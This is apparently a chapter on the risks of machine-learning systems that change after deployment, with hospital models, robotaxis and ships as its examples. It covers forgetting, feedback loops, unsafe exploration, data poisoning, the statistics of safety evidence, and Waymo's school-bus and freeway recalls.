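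The one-parameter heart monitor from the previous section shows the difficulty in miniature. It started with a "normal" rate of 80 and drifted to nearly 98 after twenty readings of 100. A common defence is to add a penalty for moving away from the old value:

$$L(\theta) = \tfrac{1}{2}(\theta - 100)^2 + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}(\theta - 80)^2$$

The loss is lowest at $\theta = (100 + 80\lambda)/(1 + \lambda)$. With $\lambda = 0$ there is no penalty, and the monitor ends up at 100. With $\lambda = 1$ it settles at 90, and with a very large $\lambda$ it stays close to 80 and has practically stopped learning. Researchers call this the trade-off between plasticity, the ability to learn new things, and stability, the ability to keep old ones. A network with millions of parameters can usually do both better than a monitor with one, but someone still has to choose $\lambda$.

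Burgon and colleagues suggest that how plastic a model should be depends on how often it changes. A developer who retrains rarely, on a large and varied dataset, can allow more plasticity because each dataset represents the whole intended population. With frequent updates, the same plasticity could make the model adjust to every fluctuation in the data. In the US Navy's prototype for carrier decks, Goodman and colleagues gave the running system a fixed set of test images so it could check whether it had lost an old skill. This check can only detect the loss of skills that the images test.

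### Learning, potential and retention

A developer who updates a model usually has to update the test data as well, because old test data stop representing current patients and repeated use encourages overfitting to them. This makes a better score ambiguous, since either the model improved or the test got easier. Burgon and colleagues propose three measures to separate the two. They write $S(M_V|D_V)$ for the score of model version $V$ on the test data collected for that version. The first two measures are

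$$\text{learning} = S(M_V|D_V) - S(M_{V-1}|D_V)$$

$$\text{potential} = S(M_{V-1}|D_{V-1}) - S(M_{V-1}|D_V)$$

The learning measure compares the new and old versions on the same new data. The potential measure compares the old version's scores on the old and new data, so it is high when the old version does worse on the new data and an update could help.

In their toy example, a score rises from 0.6 to 0.8 after an update. If the old version would also have scored 0.8 on the new data, learning is 0.8 − 0.8 = 0 and potential is 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2, so the whole increase came from an easier test. If the old version would have scored 0.6 on the new data, learning is 0.2 and potential is zero, so the model improved. By definition, the change in the score equals learning minus potential. The score can therefore stay steady even when the model is learning a great deal, if the data are also getting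 harder.

The third measure looks back at the older test sets:

$$\text{retention} = \sum_{v=0}^{V-1} S(M_V|D_v)\, W(V-1-v), \qquad W(t) \propto e^{-\lambda t}$$

Retention is an average of the new version's scores on all earlier test data, with weights that add up to one and shrink with age. (Here $\lambda$ sets how fast the weights shrink and is unrelated to the penalty above.) Burgon and colleagues use $\lambda = 0.5$. At the third update, this gives the three earlier datasets weights of about 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19, from newest to oldest. A model that scores 0.9 on the two newer datasets and 0.5 on the oldest would still have a retention of 0.83. That is reasonable if the oldest data describe a scanner that the hospital has thrown away, but the same weights could hide a large drop in how well a ship's network handles ice. The developer can choose other weights, and probably should for rare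 but dangerous conditions.

Burgon and colleagues tested the measures in three experiments with a network that classified chest X-rays as showing disease or not. Each experiment used a first version of the network and four updates, with 1,050 patients for training and 300 for testing at every step. They repeated each experiment 25 times. They simulated a changing population by altering the mix of images from two archives and two X-ray techniques.

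In the first experiment, the mix changed gradually. Learning stayed close to potential, and both performance and retention were fairly stable. The second experiment used the same gradual change, but after the first version the researchers froze every layer of the network except the last. Retention again stayed fairly stable, but learning never reached potential and performance slowly declined.

The third experiment moved through three populations at a faster pace. Performance rose unevenly and peaked at the second update, when potential was lowest. Much of that peak probably came from easier test data. At the third update, which introduced a new population, performance dipped slightly even though learning jumped and retention improved. A manager who looked only at performance would have preferred the second update, even though the model learned much more from the third.

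These conditions were mild. Half the patients in every dataset were sick and half were healthy, so the disease never became more or less common. The labels came from archives, so the model could not influence them the way it can in a working hospital.

### Overfitting to recent data

A model overfits when it adapts to accidental features of its training data. This is more likely with recent data because there is so little of it. If the true rate of a complication is 10 percent, the rate among 50 recent patients can easily be anywhere from 2 to 18 percent, while among 5,000 patients it will nearly always be between 9 and 11 percent.

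A large amount of data doesn't help if it all comes from an unusual period. For example, a robotaxi might retrain on its latest drives during the school holidays. It would pass schools hundreds of times without a child running into the road, so its estimate of that risk would fall just before term starts. A test on drives from the same weeks would confirm the new estimate. Burgon and colleagues warn that when training and test data shift together like this, measured performance can rise while performance in practice drops.

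Automatic retraining can also start when the data have not changed over time. The system that Tzanis and Klontzas built retrains a network when at least one of several measures falls by more than 5 percent, and it retrained 8 of their 18 networks. Six of the eight worked on datasets that the researchers had split at random, so the passage of time cannot explain those drops. The extra training helped in the examples they describe, but every unnecessary update is another chance for a network to forget something, and they did not test for forgetting directly.

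*High Time for Pathology AI* recommends finding the cause of a decline before deciding whether to retrain. This is sensible but difficult for hospitals. *Considering the missing science of retraining and maintenance in medical artificial intelligence* (2026) argues that academic medicine has no systematic science of retraining.

### Feedback loops

The next mechanism can affect a model that works, even with ordinary data and careful testing. In an invented example, a hospital's model identifies 1,000 high-risk patients a year, 200 of whom would deteriorate without extra care. The model correctly puts the group's risk at 20 percent, above the alert threshold of 15 percent. The alerts prompt early treatment, which prevents deterioration in half of the 200, so the hospital records only 100 deteriorations.

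At the end of the year the developer retrains the model on those records. In them, 100 of 1,000 patients deteriorated, so the new estimate is 10 percent, which is below the threshold. The alerts therefore stop.

| Year | Alerts | Patients who deteriorate | Estimated risk after retraining on that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | On | 100 | 10% |
| 2 | Off | 200 | 20% |
| 3 | On | 100 | 10% |
| 4 | Off | 200 | 20% |

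Every second year, 100 patients deteriorate whose deterioration could have been prevented. Keeping older data only delays the problem. If the training data also include 1,000 patients from before the alerts existed, the estimate after the first year is 300 out of 2,000, or exactly 15 percent. After another year of alerts it is 400 out of 3,000, or 13.3 percent, and the alerts stop.

The risk is 20 percent without an alert and 10 percent with one, but the retrained model can't distinguish the two because its training data don't record which patients got extra care in response to an alert. A robotaxi could have the same problem. If it slows down beside parked vans, its records will contain few near misses there, and a planner trained on those records might learn that slowing down is unnecessary.

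Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, simulated a feedback loop in which false alarms come true. Their model predicts which intensive care patients will die. If it wrongly predicts death, doctors may switch the patient to palliative care, which relieves suffering but doesn't try to cure. The patient then dies, and the wrong prediction looks correct in the record.

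The simulations used 31,269 intensive care stays from one hospital, about 10 percent of which ended in death. The model was set to wrongly flag 20 percent of the survivors. In the simulation with full trust in the model, every wrongly flagged survivor was recorded as a death in the next round of training data. For every 1,000 patients, that adds about 180 false records of death to about 100 real ones. The false positive rate (the share of survivors that the model flags) rose with each update. In a test with logistic regression, a simple type of model, the AUC stayed stable even as the false positive rate rose, because AUC measures how well a model ranks patients by risk and the ranking hardly changed.

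The usual advice to update a model also failed under the feedback loop. A random forest that the researchers updated every year did much better than one they never updated after 1997 when the data were clean, but worse when the loop was present. The false positive rate rose fastest when the model took a single training step on the newest batch, which is the method closest to continual learning after deployment. Retraining on the past year alone was also among the worst methods, although an earlier study had recommended it for the same hospital after it changed its record system. Using all available data slowed the rise in the false positive rate but did not stop it.

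As Adam and colleagues say, this is a worst-case analysis. It assumes that a wrong prediction of death is always fatal, and that only the patients the model flags are at risk from it. When the simulated doctors trusted the model less, the false positive rate generally rose more slowly.

Vaid, Sawant and colleagues, in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care* (2023), also studied loops between models. According to OR Manager's *Study evaluates the effectiveness of predictive AI in healthcare settings, identifies shortcomings* (2023), they used data from 130,000 critical care admissions in New York and Boston to simulate three situations: retraining a model after it has been in use, building a new model after another has been in use, and using two models at once. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time*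 (2023) reports that the models, which predicted kidney injury and death, could impair themselves and each other. For example, if an alert about a patient's kidneys leads to treatment that also prevents a death, the mortality model's next training data change even though nobody has acted on that model's predictions.

There is much less evidence from real hospitals. In 2018, *A Review of Challenges and Opportunities in Machine Learning for Health* stated that nobody had yet observed such loops in healthcare, only in predictive policing. Developers now encounter conditions in which they could arise. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* describes a new version of a risk score in Scotland. Family doctors there can already see the old version's scores and may act on them, so their patients' records may already reflect those scores.

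In their 2026 study of the second version of the Epic model, Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if a doctor had ordered both antibiotics and a laboratory culture. This raises a related problem, because an alert can prompt a doctor to order both, which would make the alert look correct. The share of patients counted as having sepsis didn't change at any of the four sites, so the effect was probably small there. But the old version had already been raising alerts at those sites, so this comparison can't show how it had affected the records.

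### Harm that looks like accuracy

A prediction can also do harm by coming true, even if the model is never retrained. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) gives a hypothetical example. A hospital treats all its end-stage cancer patients with radiotherapy. Because of the side effects, it decides to treat only those a model predicts will live longest, who are the patients with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation, so the hospital now withholds treatment from the patients it would help.

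A hypothetical example shows why the usual monitoring would miss this. Suppose 100 patients have slow-growing tumours, and 70 of them survive for six months with or without radiotherapy. Another 100 have fast-growing tumours, and 40 of them survive that long with radiotherapy but only 20 without it. The new policy raises the model's AUC from 0.65 to 0.75 because survival now differs more between the two groups. The model therefore appears to have improved, although 20 more patients have died within six months.

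van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that such cases exist in a simplified setting, where the model uses a single yes-or-no feature and the hospital previously treated either everyone or no one. In their numerical experiments, some harmful policies raised the AUC by more than 0.1. They also prove that if a model is well calibrated both before and after doctors start to use it, then it has made no difference to outcomes. Either nobody's treatment changed, or it changed only for patients to whom the treatment made no difference.

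This second result complicates the earlier case for retraining. In the hospital with 1,000 high-risk patients, the model predicts that 20 percent will deteriorate, but only 10 percent do because its alerts work. A monitoring program that treats the resulting poor calibration as decay would trigger retraining and destroy the benefit. In the Australian study, nobody acted on the predictions, so the loss of calibration was decay. A developer has to know what people did with the predictions before deciding whether poor calibration is decay.

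### Remedies for feedback loops

The simplest remedy that Adam and colleagues tested is to exclude from the new training data every patient the model flagged. It came closest to an ideal method that removes exactly the false labels, but it stops the model from learning from most of the new severe cases, including any new form of the disease that it happens to catch. Removing a random selection of the surplus positive cases worked nearly as well, while the more sophisticated method of removing the cases the model was least confident about worked worse.

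Health systems could also track which patients a prediction affected. Vaid recommends that they set this up promptly, according to Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*. In the invented hospital, the developer would at least see from such records that the 10 percent came from patients with alerts. The developer still could not get the 20 percent figure from them, because no comparable patients went without alerts that year.

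Only a comparison group can show whether the model helps. Van Amsterdam and colleagues regard a cluster randomised trial as the best test. In such a trial, some caregivers, chosen at random, have access to the model and others do not. If the model helps, the second group's patients receive worse care during the trial. Comparing outcomes before and after the model's introduction is cheaper, but other changes in the meantime can also affect outcomes. The researchers also recommend models that predict a patient's outcome under each possible treatment, which is what a doctor wants to know. Such models avoid the confusion between 10 and 20 percent, but they too need data on similar patients who got different treatments.

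A running system could create such a comparison itself by occasionally varying its decisions at random. Other researchers have proposed this, but Adam and colleagues reject it for hospitals because doctors would stop trusting a model that gives different answers for similar patients.

### Unsafe exploration

Reinforcement learning depends on such variation. The system tries an action, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts itself to earn more reward in future. It has to explore, which means trying actions whose results are still uncertain, because otherwise it may settle for a mediocre action and never discover a better one.

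Suppose a fleet of 1,000 robotaxis learns in traffic how small a gap it can merge into. Each car merges 50 times a day and tries a smaller gap than usual in 1 percent of merges, so the fleet makes 500 trials a day. If the smaller gap causes a crash once in 10,000 merges and the usual gap once in 100,000, two months of trials will cause about three crashes, compared with 0.3 at the usual gap. The fleet can learn that the smaller gap is dangerous only from such crashes, and the difference would begin to stand out from chance only after about three of them.

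Chakraborty (2026), in *Beyond P-Values*, discusses a standard way to add up such costs, called regret:

$$R(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \bigl[\ell(a_t) - \ell(a_t^*)\bigr]$$

Here $\ell(a_t)$ is the loss from the action taken at time $t$, and $\ell(a_t^*)$ is the loss from the action that would have been best in hindsight. Regret also grows when a system never explores. Chakraborty's example is a program that keeps recommending observation instead of treatment for slow-growing cancers. This advice is right on average, but the delays in treatment add up for patients whose disease unexpectedly progresses.

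In a sum of this kind, many small gains can outweigh a few terrible outcomes. Chakraborty therefore argues that exploration in clinics needs ethical limits, safety requirements and a loss function that gives severe harm extra weight. The insulin pump from the previous section has such a limit in simple form, since it can never try a dose outside its approved range.

Self-driving car companies can do this exploration in a simulator, as Pony AI does, where a crash does no harm. Robotaxi companies' published accounts of their development contain no evidence that their cars experiment this way with passengers on board.

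### Corrupted and poisoned data

Faulty data harm any model that trains on them, but the amount of harm depends on how the model updates. Suppose a loose electrode gives the heart monitor a single reading of 300 beats per minute. Continual learning with a step size of 0.1 would raise the "normal" rate from 80 to 102 and the alarm limit from 110 to 132. If the manufacturer instead averaged that reading with 9,999 others around 80, the normal rate would rise by about 0.02.

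A system that labels its own training data can also corrupt that data even when its sensors work correctly. In Goodman and colleagues' design, images that the networks classify with confidence are added to their training data. If a network confidently mistakes a tractor on the flight deck for an aircraft, the image is labelled as an aircraft, and the next round of training reinforces the mistake.

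Poisoning is deliberate corruption of a model by someone who wants it to fail. A ship could be vulnerable if it learned to recognise vessels by matching its camera images with the vessel types broadcast over AIS. A crew that repeatedly sailed past while broadcasting a false type could teach it to misidentify boats like theirs. This example is hypothetical, based on how such a system would work.

The closest measurement of an attack on training data comes from a sepsis experiment in which Afdideh and colleagues deliberately corrupted 25,000 records. The retrained model caught only 43 percent of sepsis cases, and their checks rejected it. A competent attacker would probably aim for a smaller effect that is harder to detect, for example by feeding the heart monitor many plausible readings of 95 instead of one implausible reading of 300.

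### Which systems are exposed

Unsafe exploration is mainly a risk for systems that learn continually in use, since a fixed version doesn't experiment unless its makers build random variation into it. The other four mechanisms also affect versioned learning, which is how most cars and medical devices change today. Testing each version before release can catch forgetting if the test data include the old conditions, overfitting if the test data come from a different period than the training data, and gross corruption if somebody has checked the labels. Under continual learning, a single bad batch of data can take effect immediately.

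The release test is least useful against feedback loops, because the test data usually come from the same records as the training data. In the invented hospital, the retrained model would pass a calibration test on the latest year, since it predicts that 10 percent of patients will deteriorate and 10 percent did. The old model would fail the same test, although it was keeping 100 people a year from deteriorating. The update would count as an improvement even on Burgon and colleagues' measure of learning, if calibration were the score. Locking the model is not a complete defence either, because the hospital in the radiotherapy example causes harm with a model that never changes.

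## What past safety evidence is worth after a system has changed

Test results and accident records describe a system as it was when somebody collected them. Alan Winfield, a roboticist at the University of the West of England, argued in Robohub's *The infrastructure of life part 1* (2017) that a system's safety certificate is invalid as soon as the system has learned. Certification assumes that the system will never change, but a system that learns changes its behaviour by definition. He gave this as a very good reason why aircraft autopilots don't learn.

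The argument is that approval rests on evidence about a particular system, and learning turns that system into a different one, so the old evidence no longer applies. A ship's computer that learned continually would raise this problem after every update. Robotaxis and most medical devices, which change through versioned learning, raise it at each release.

### Does learning void a certificate?

The first premise is only partly true. A test score applies to one set of parameters, but other evidence concerns things that an update doesn't change, such as the brakes, the sensors and the company's testing methods. Forty releases without a serious fault are some reason to trust the forty-first. A test of the forty-first version is stronger evidence because it can reveal faults in that version, while the release record only shows how rarely the company's updates go wrong.

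The second premise is true, but the value of past safety evidence depends heavily on how much the behaviour changes. The size of the parameter change is a poor guide to this, because many small changes can add up and some large ones have no effect. In a toy network of 20 layers, each with a single unit that multiplies its input by 1, an input of 1 gives an output of 1. If an update raises every weight by 10 percent, the output becomes $1.1^{20}$, or about 6.7. Swapping two units in the same layer of a larger network, along with all their connections, can change many parameters by a lot but leaves the output unchanged.

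Engineers can calculate an upper limit on how much the output can change by multiplying together the maximum amplification of each layer. For networks with many layers, this limit is usually far too high to be useful. Even a tiny change in the output can matter if a threshold comes after it. If a car brakes when the score for "pedestrian" reaches 0.5, a drop from 0.501 to 0.499 means it doesn't brake. So there is no good substitute for measuring the new version's behaviour.

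The conclusion is too strong. Evidence about a slightly different system still has some value, but using it requires an additional assumption about how the two systems are related, and the evidence is only as good as that assumption. In *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems*, Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2020) are more careful than Winfield on this point. They write that learning in operation *can* invalidate an accepted assurance case (a structured argument that a system is dependable), and they prefer to revise such arguments between missions rather than during them.

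They also suggest treating assurance as a probability. Their example is an unmanned aircraft taxiing along a runway. A neural network with more than two million parameters uses camera images to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline. They measure assurance as the probability that the true distance is less than two metres. Unlike a certificate, which is either valid or not, this probability can fall slightly after a small change. Winfield thinks the problem is "hard but not intractable".

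### How many miles it takes to show that deaths are rare

A change to the software costs more when the lost evidence took a long time to collect, and evidence about rare events takes a very long time. Suppose that every mile carries the same small probability $p$ of a fatal crash. The probability of driving $n$ miles without one is $(1-p)^n$. To claim with confidence $C$ that the true rate is below $p$, a fleet has to drive so far without a death that such a run would have had a probability of at most $1-C$ at a rate of $p$:

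$$(1-p)^n = 1-C \quad\Rightarrow\quad n = \frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln(1-p)}$$

In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) of the RAND Corporation applied this formula to US road deaths. Americans had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so $p = 1.09 \times 10^{-8}$. With $C = 0.95$, the numerator is −3.00, and $n$ is 275 million miles if nobody dies. If one person dies, the same confidence requires about 435 million miles.

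A fleet that drives 5 million miles a week (an illustrative figure, though Waymo has reported more than 4 million) would need 55 weeks. But the formula uses the same $p$ for every mile, which makes sense only if the software doesn't change during that time. If the company releases a new version every eight weeks, each version drives 40 million miles. Forty million miles without a death show, at 95 percent confidence, only that the rate is below 7.5 per 100 million, which is almost seven times the human average. The fleet would have to be about seven times as large to show within eight weeks that a version has a lower death rate than human drivers.

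Injuries are much more common than deaths, so this problem mostly disappears for them. At Waymo's published rates, human drivers would have about 151 injury crashes in 40 million miles, while Waymo's cars would have about 27. That gap would show up within a couple of weeks. It takes longer to see that a version is worse than the one before it. If the rate of injury crashes rose by half, the fleet would have about 40 in eight weeks instead of 27, and the company would need most of that time to be fairly sure the increase wasn't chance. So a developer can measure a single version's injury rate directly, but has to infer its death rate from its injury rate or from the records of older versions.

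### Carrying evidence from one version to the next

The most common method is regression testing, in which the developer reruns the tests that the old version passed. This works if the tests cover the situations where the new version behaves differently. But the developer usually chooses tests with past failures in mind, and an update can introduce a new kind of failure.

Simulation can cover many more situations, but its results assume that simulated road users behave like real ones. Baidu's simulator can generate 100,000 km a day, so it would need about 12 years to cover 275 million miles. Developers therefore concentrate on dangerous situations rather than mileage. To turn the results into an accident rate, they also have to know how often each situation occurs on real roads, which they can only estimate from real driving.

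In a paired comparison, the developer runs both versions on the same situations. Suppose the old version fails in 100 of 10,000 recorded encounters and the new one in 90. If each version had met a different set of encounters, a difference of 10 could easily be chance, since the random variation in that difference would be about 14. But if both met the same encounters, they might share most of their failures. The new version might avoid 20 of the old failures and add 10 new ones, and only those 30 cases affect the comparison. The random variation in the difference is then about 5.5, so a difference of 10 is reasonable, though not conclusive, evidence of an improvement.

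This method assumes that the recorded encounters are a fair sample and that other road users would have behaved the same way with the new version. The second assumption is shaky because a cyclist in a recording can't react when the new version brakes earlier. The new version can also have a better total and still be more dangerous, for example if the 20 fixed cases were awkward stops and the 10 broken ones involve children.

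Statisticians have also tried to work out how much confidence the old evidence can justify. In ordinary Bayesian statistics, an assessor starts with a probability for every possible failure rate (the prior) and updates it as miles come in. Nobody can really justify such a detailed prior for a new piece of software. Conservative Bayesian inference, which Zhao, Salako, Strigini and colleagues (2020) applied to self-driving cars in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, asks for much less. In a simple case, the assessor states only a probability $\theta$ that the failure rate is no higher than some very good value $\varepsilon$. The method then takes the worst prior that fits this statement. After $n$ miles without a failure, the confidence that the rate is no higher than the required value $p^*$ is at least

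$$\frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n + (1-\theta)(1-p^*)^n}$$

The worst prior puts all the probability of a good system exactly at $\varepsilon$ and the rest just above $p^*$, where a bad system is hardest to tell from an acceptable one. Suppose $p^*$ is the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and $\varepsilon$ is a tenth of it. An assessor who is 90 percent sure beforehand that the system's rate is no higher than $\varepsilon$ needs about 76 million miles without a death to be 95 percent confident that it is no higher than $p^*$. An assessor who is only 50 percent sure needs about 300 million, more than Kalra and Paddock calculated.

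Confidence in a new version depends largely on what the assessor believed at the start, and that belief has to come largely from the old version's record. Suppose the assessor is 95 percent sure that the old version meets the target and 90 percent sure that the update has not made it worse. The chance that either belief is wrong is at most 15 percent, so the new version meets the target with a probability of at least 85 percent. This is fine for one update, but after ten updates with 10 percent doubt each, the guaranteed minimum falls to zero. With 1 percent doubt per update, the minimum is still 85 percent after ten updates but only 45 percent after fifty. New miles on each version can restore some of the confidence, but engineers would have to be very sure of each update for the old evidence to remain useful.

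An assessor who reuses the old version's prior for a new version can become too confident, even if the new version is certain to be more reliable. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced by a Thought-to-be-Better One* (Littlewood, Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2020) describes this problem. Suppose the old version had a 10 percent chance of containing a fault that caused a crash every million miles on average. The new version has a 10 percent chance of containing a milder fault that causes a crash every 100 million miles on average, and it drives 10 million miles without crashing. An assessor using the old prior would conclude that a fault is practically impossible, because a fault that causes a crash every million miles would have shown up by then. But the milder fault would probably not have caused a crash yet, so its probability is still about 9 percent.

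### Waymo's crash record

Waymo publishes the largest set of crash statistics for driverless cars. Its latest comparison with human drivers covers 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company uses police reports to calculate how often human drivers of passenger vehicles crash on similar streets, and adjusts that rate for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. The comparison counts Waymo's crashes regardless of who was at fault.

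| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79–85% |

The intervals in the last column are calculated from Waymo's published rates and differences, using an exact Poisson method that treats the benchmark as known. Waymo uses a slightly different method, so its own intervals may differ a little. The first row has the widest interval because it is based on only about three Waymo crashes, compared with about 58 for human drivers.

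These differences are large, and chance does not plausibly explain them. The benchmark is the weaker part of the comparison. Police never hear about many minor crashes involving human drivers, so Waymo assumes that 32 percent of injury crashes go unreported and raises the human rate accordingly. Without this correction, the benchmark would be about 2.56 and the reduction 74 percent instead of 82 percent. Waymo does not correct the other two rows, which probably makes human drivers look somewhat better there than they are. The company concedes that no perfect comparison exists.

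Waymo also did the analysis itself. Hawkins, a transportation editor at The Verge, reported that some safety advocates consider the data incomplete. But Waymo takes its crash data from reports that all such operators must file with the federal government, and it publishes files that let outsiders repeat the calculation. An earlier version of the comparison, covering 56.7 million miles, appeared in the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* as *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025). The Los Angeles Times did its own analysis of the federal data and found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling (*California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*, 2026).

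For a system that changes, a bigger limitation is that the totals pool every software version. The data files that Waymo (2025) lists in its release notes break down miles by location and crashes by outcome, but neither by software release. Outsiders can partly make up for this by comparing editions. Waymo reported 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers at about 170 million miles, and it reports the same figure at 271 million. If the benchmark hasn't changed much, the software of the last 100 million miles must have been about as good on average as the software before it. This is a useful answer to Winfield because the cars' safety record held up as they changed.

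An average over 100 million miles can hide one bad release. In the autumn of 2025, a Waymo software release made its cars drive past stopped school buses for about two months. The fleet drove about 2 million miles a week at the time, so the faulty software probably covered about 16 million miles. It caused no collisions, so it did not show up in the crash statistics.

### The school buses

Drivers in the United States generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing or its stop arm extended, and stay stopped until the signals end. Waymo's recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), traces its cars' failure to stay stopped to a software release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September. The cars already had a feature meant to stop them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The new release changed how the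 software predicted the intentions of other road users. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the way and drove on past the stop arm.

After engineers changed one part of the system, a feature they had not changed began to do harm. A regression test would have caught this only if it had included a car waiting long enough beside a stopped school bus.

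The first known case was on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then carried on. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes a case in Atlanta on the same date, possibly the same one. The car drove around the front of the bus, close to students getting off, and then down its entire left side. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October and thought similar incidents had very likely happened before.

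By then Waymo's engineers had noticed that their cars were passing school buses more often, and in October they found the cause. On 30 October the company decided to release a correction outside its normal schedule. After what the recall filing calls "successful validation", the correction reached the whole fleet between 5 and 17 November. Waymo filed the recall on 10 December. It knew of 12 traffic citations connected with the fault, the last from 14 November.

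Waymo believed that a software update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, but the school district in Austin, Texas, was not convinced. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that the district documented 19 school bus safety violations, one of them while a student was crossing the street, and that schools in Atlanta recorded six more. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that five of the Austin incidents happened in November after Waymo said it had updated its software. Some of these cars may not have received the update yet, since it took until November 17 to reach all of them. In a letter that Government Technology quotes, the district wrote that the updates were "clearly not working as intended". It wanted Waymo to stay away from schools when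 children were arriving or leaving.

Waymo's cars kept passing school buses after the recall. On 12 January 2026, one in Austin stopped correctly for a bus, then drove on because a remote worker wrongly told it that the bus's signals were not active. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a report by the NTSB, the federal board that investigates transport accidents, also notes that five other vehicles passed the same bus. So Waymo's comparison of its cars with human drivers may well be right, but it sets a low standard.

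On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, which examines whether a recall worked. The agency did so because "a majority of incidents" came after the date of the remedy, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. The query is not a finding that the remedy failed. The total number of incidents is confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog post about the filing.

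"A majority" is hard to interpret without the total. The faulty release was on the road for about eight weeks before the remedy. Roughly 35 school weeks passed between the remedy and the query, and by early 2026 the fleet was driving about twice as many miles a week. The fleet therefore drove perhaps eight or nine times as much in the second period as in the first, so most of the incidents could have come after the remedy even if it had cut the rate by four-fifths. But if incidents stopped in March along with the citations, those after the remedy happened within about 14 school weeks, and the rate can't have fallen by nearly as much. The January case also suggests that the correction may have removed the original fault while cars went on passing buses for different reasons.

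Comparing the number of violations per encounter with a stopped bus before and after the correction would settle the matter. This rate is much easier to establish than a death rate. By the formula above, about 3,000 consecutive encounters without a violation would show with 95 percent confidence that fewer than one in 1,000 results in a violation. A fleet of this size could probably record that many encounters with a single software version.

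News reports give different numbers of affected vehicles, and the official documents explain most of the differences. NHTSA estimated 2,000 when it opened its investigation in October 2025. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, which Waymo counted from its records of the software on each car, and the NTSB uses the same number. Reports of "about 3,000" or "over 3,000" are rounded from this count. The query of November 2026 covers 2,895 vehicles, 172 fewer than the recall. Those 172 may have left the fleet by then, but this is a guess.

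### Construction zones and the freeway ban

In 2026 Waymo went through a similar sequence on freeways. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six cases in April in which cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving, introduced measures to help its cars identify closures, and then lifted the restriction. On 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. The software had either failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much weight to avoiding other hazards.

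Waymo restricted freeway driving again and recalled all 3,871 of its vehicles that could drive on freeways without a driver. The new software recognised construction zones better, gave them higher priority, and slowed the car when it might be in one. Waymo installed it between 16 and 29 June and began returning to freeways on 25 June, although the halt in California lasted until late July.

On 5 November three Waymo cars entered a closed section of Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day another tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280 (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned Waymo from freeways on 11 November, finding "an imminent hazard to public safety" (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction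 zone incidents*). The DMV stressed that the incidents had happened after Waymo's corrective measures, and it will lift the ban only once the company shows that its measures are effective.

During the nationwide halt that followed, Waymo kept testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. It was still working on a remedy when it filed the recall over closed freeway lanes on 19 November, according to The Straits Times. The company said nobody had been hurt and there had been no collisions on Route 101.

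This last point is weaker than it sounds. The spring and November incidents together involved 16 cars that entered construction zones. Even if none of them hit anything, the collision rate could still be as high as one in six entries, at 95 percent confidence, by the formula for rare events. Waymo's 95 percent reduction in serious crashes is good evidence about city streets, but the benchmark leaves out freeways. The DMV was asking about a construction site at freeway speed with workers on foot, and the relevant evidence there was that two rounds of corrections had not stopped the cars from driving in.

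These cases show that a developer can validate a correction, install it on every car, and still misjudge how well it works in traffic. A recall remedy is itself a new version, usually with much less evidence behind it than the version it replaces. It would be unfair to conclude that Waymo's updates generally make its cars worse, since the crash record suggests the opposite and the company found the school-bus fault within weeks of its release.

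### Hospitals and ships

Hospitals can test a changed system more easily than robotaxi companies can, because the events they want to predict are common. If 7 percent of the 4,067 patients in Afdideh and colleagues' sepsis test had sepsis, the test included about 285 cases, enough to measure a sensitivity of 72 percent to within about five percentage points. If the labelled records exist, a developer can repeat such a test for every version in an afternoon. The developer then hardly needs the old version's results, although feedback loops can still make the records misleading.

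Safety evidence is harder to gather for ships than for cars, because few cargo ships use learned navigation software and those that do still rely on people. No shipping company appears to publish figures comparable to Waymo's. Suppose ten autonomous ships each made 300 short voyages a year, and a regulator wanted to know whether a serious accident happens less than once in 10,000 voyages. By the same formula, this would take about 30,000 voyages without a serious accident, or ten years. An operator would almost certainly update the software in that time.

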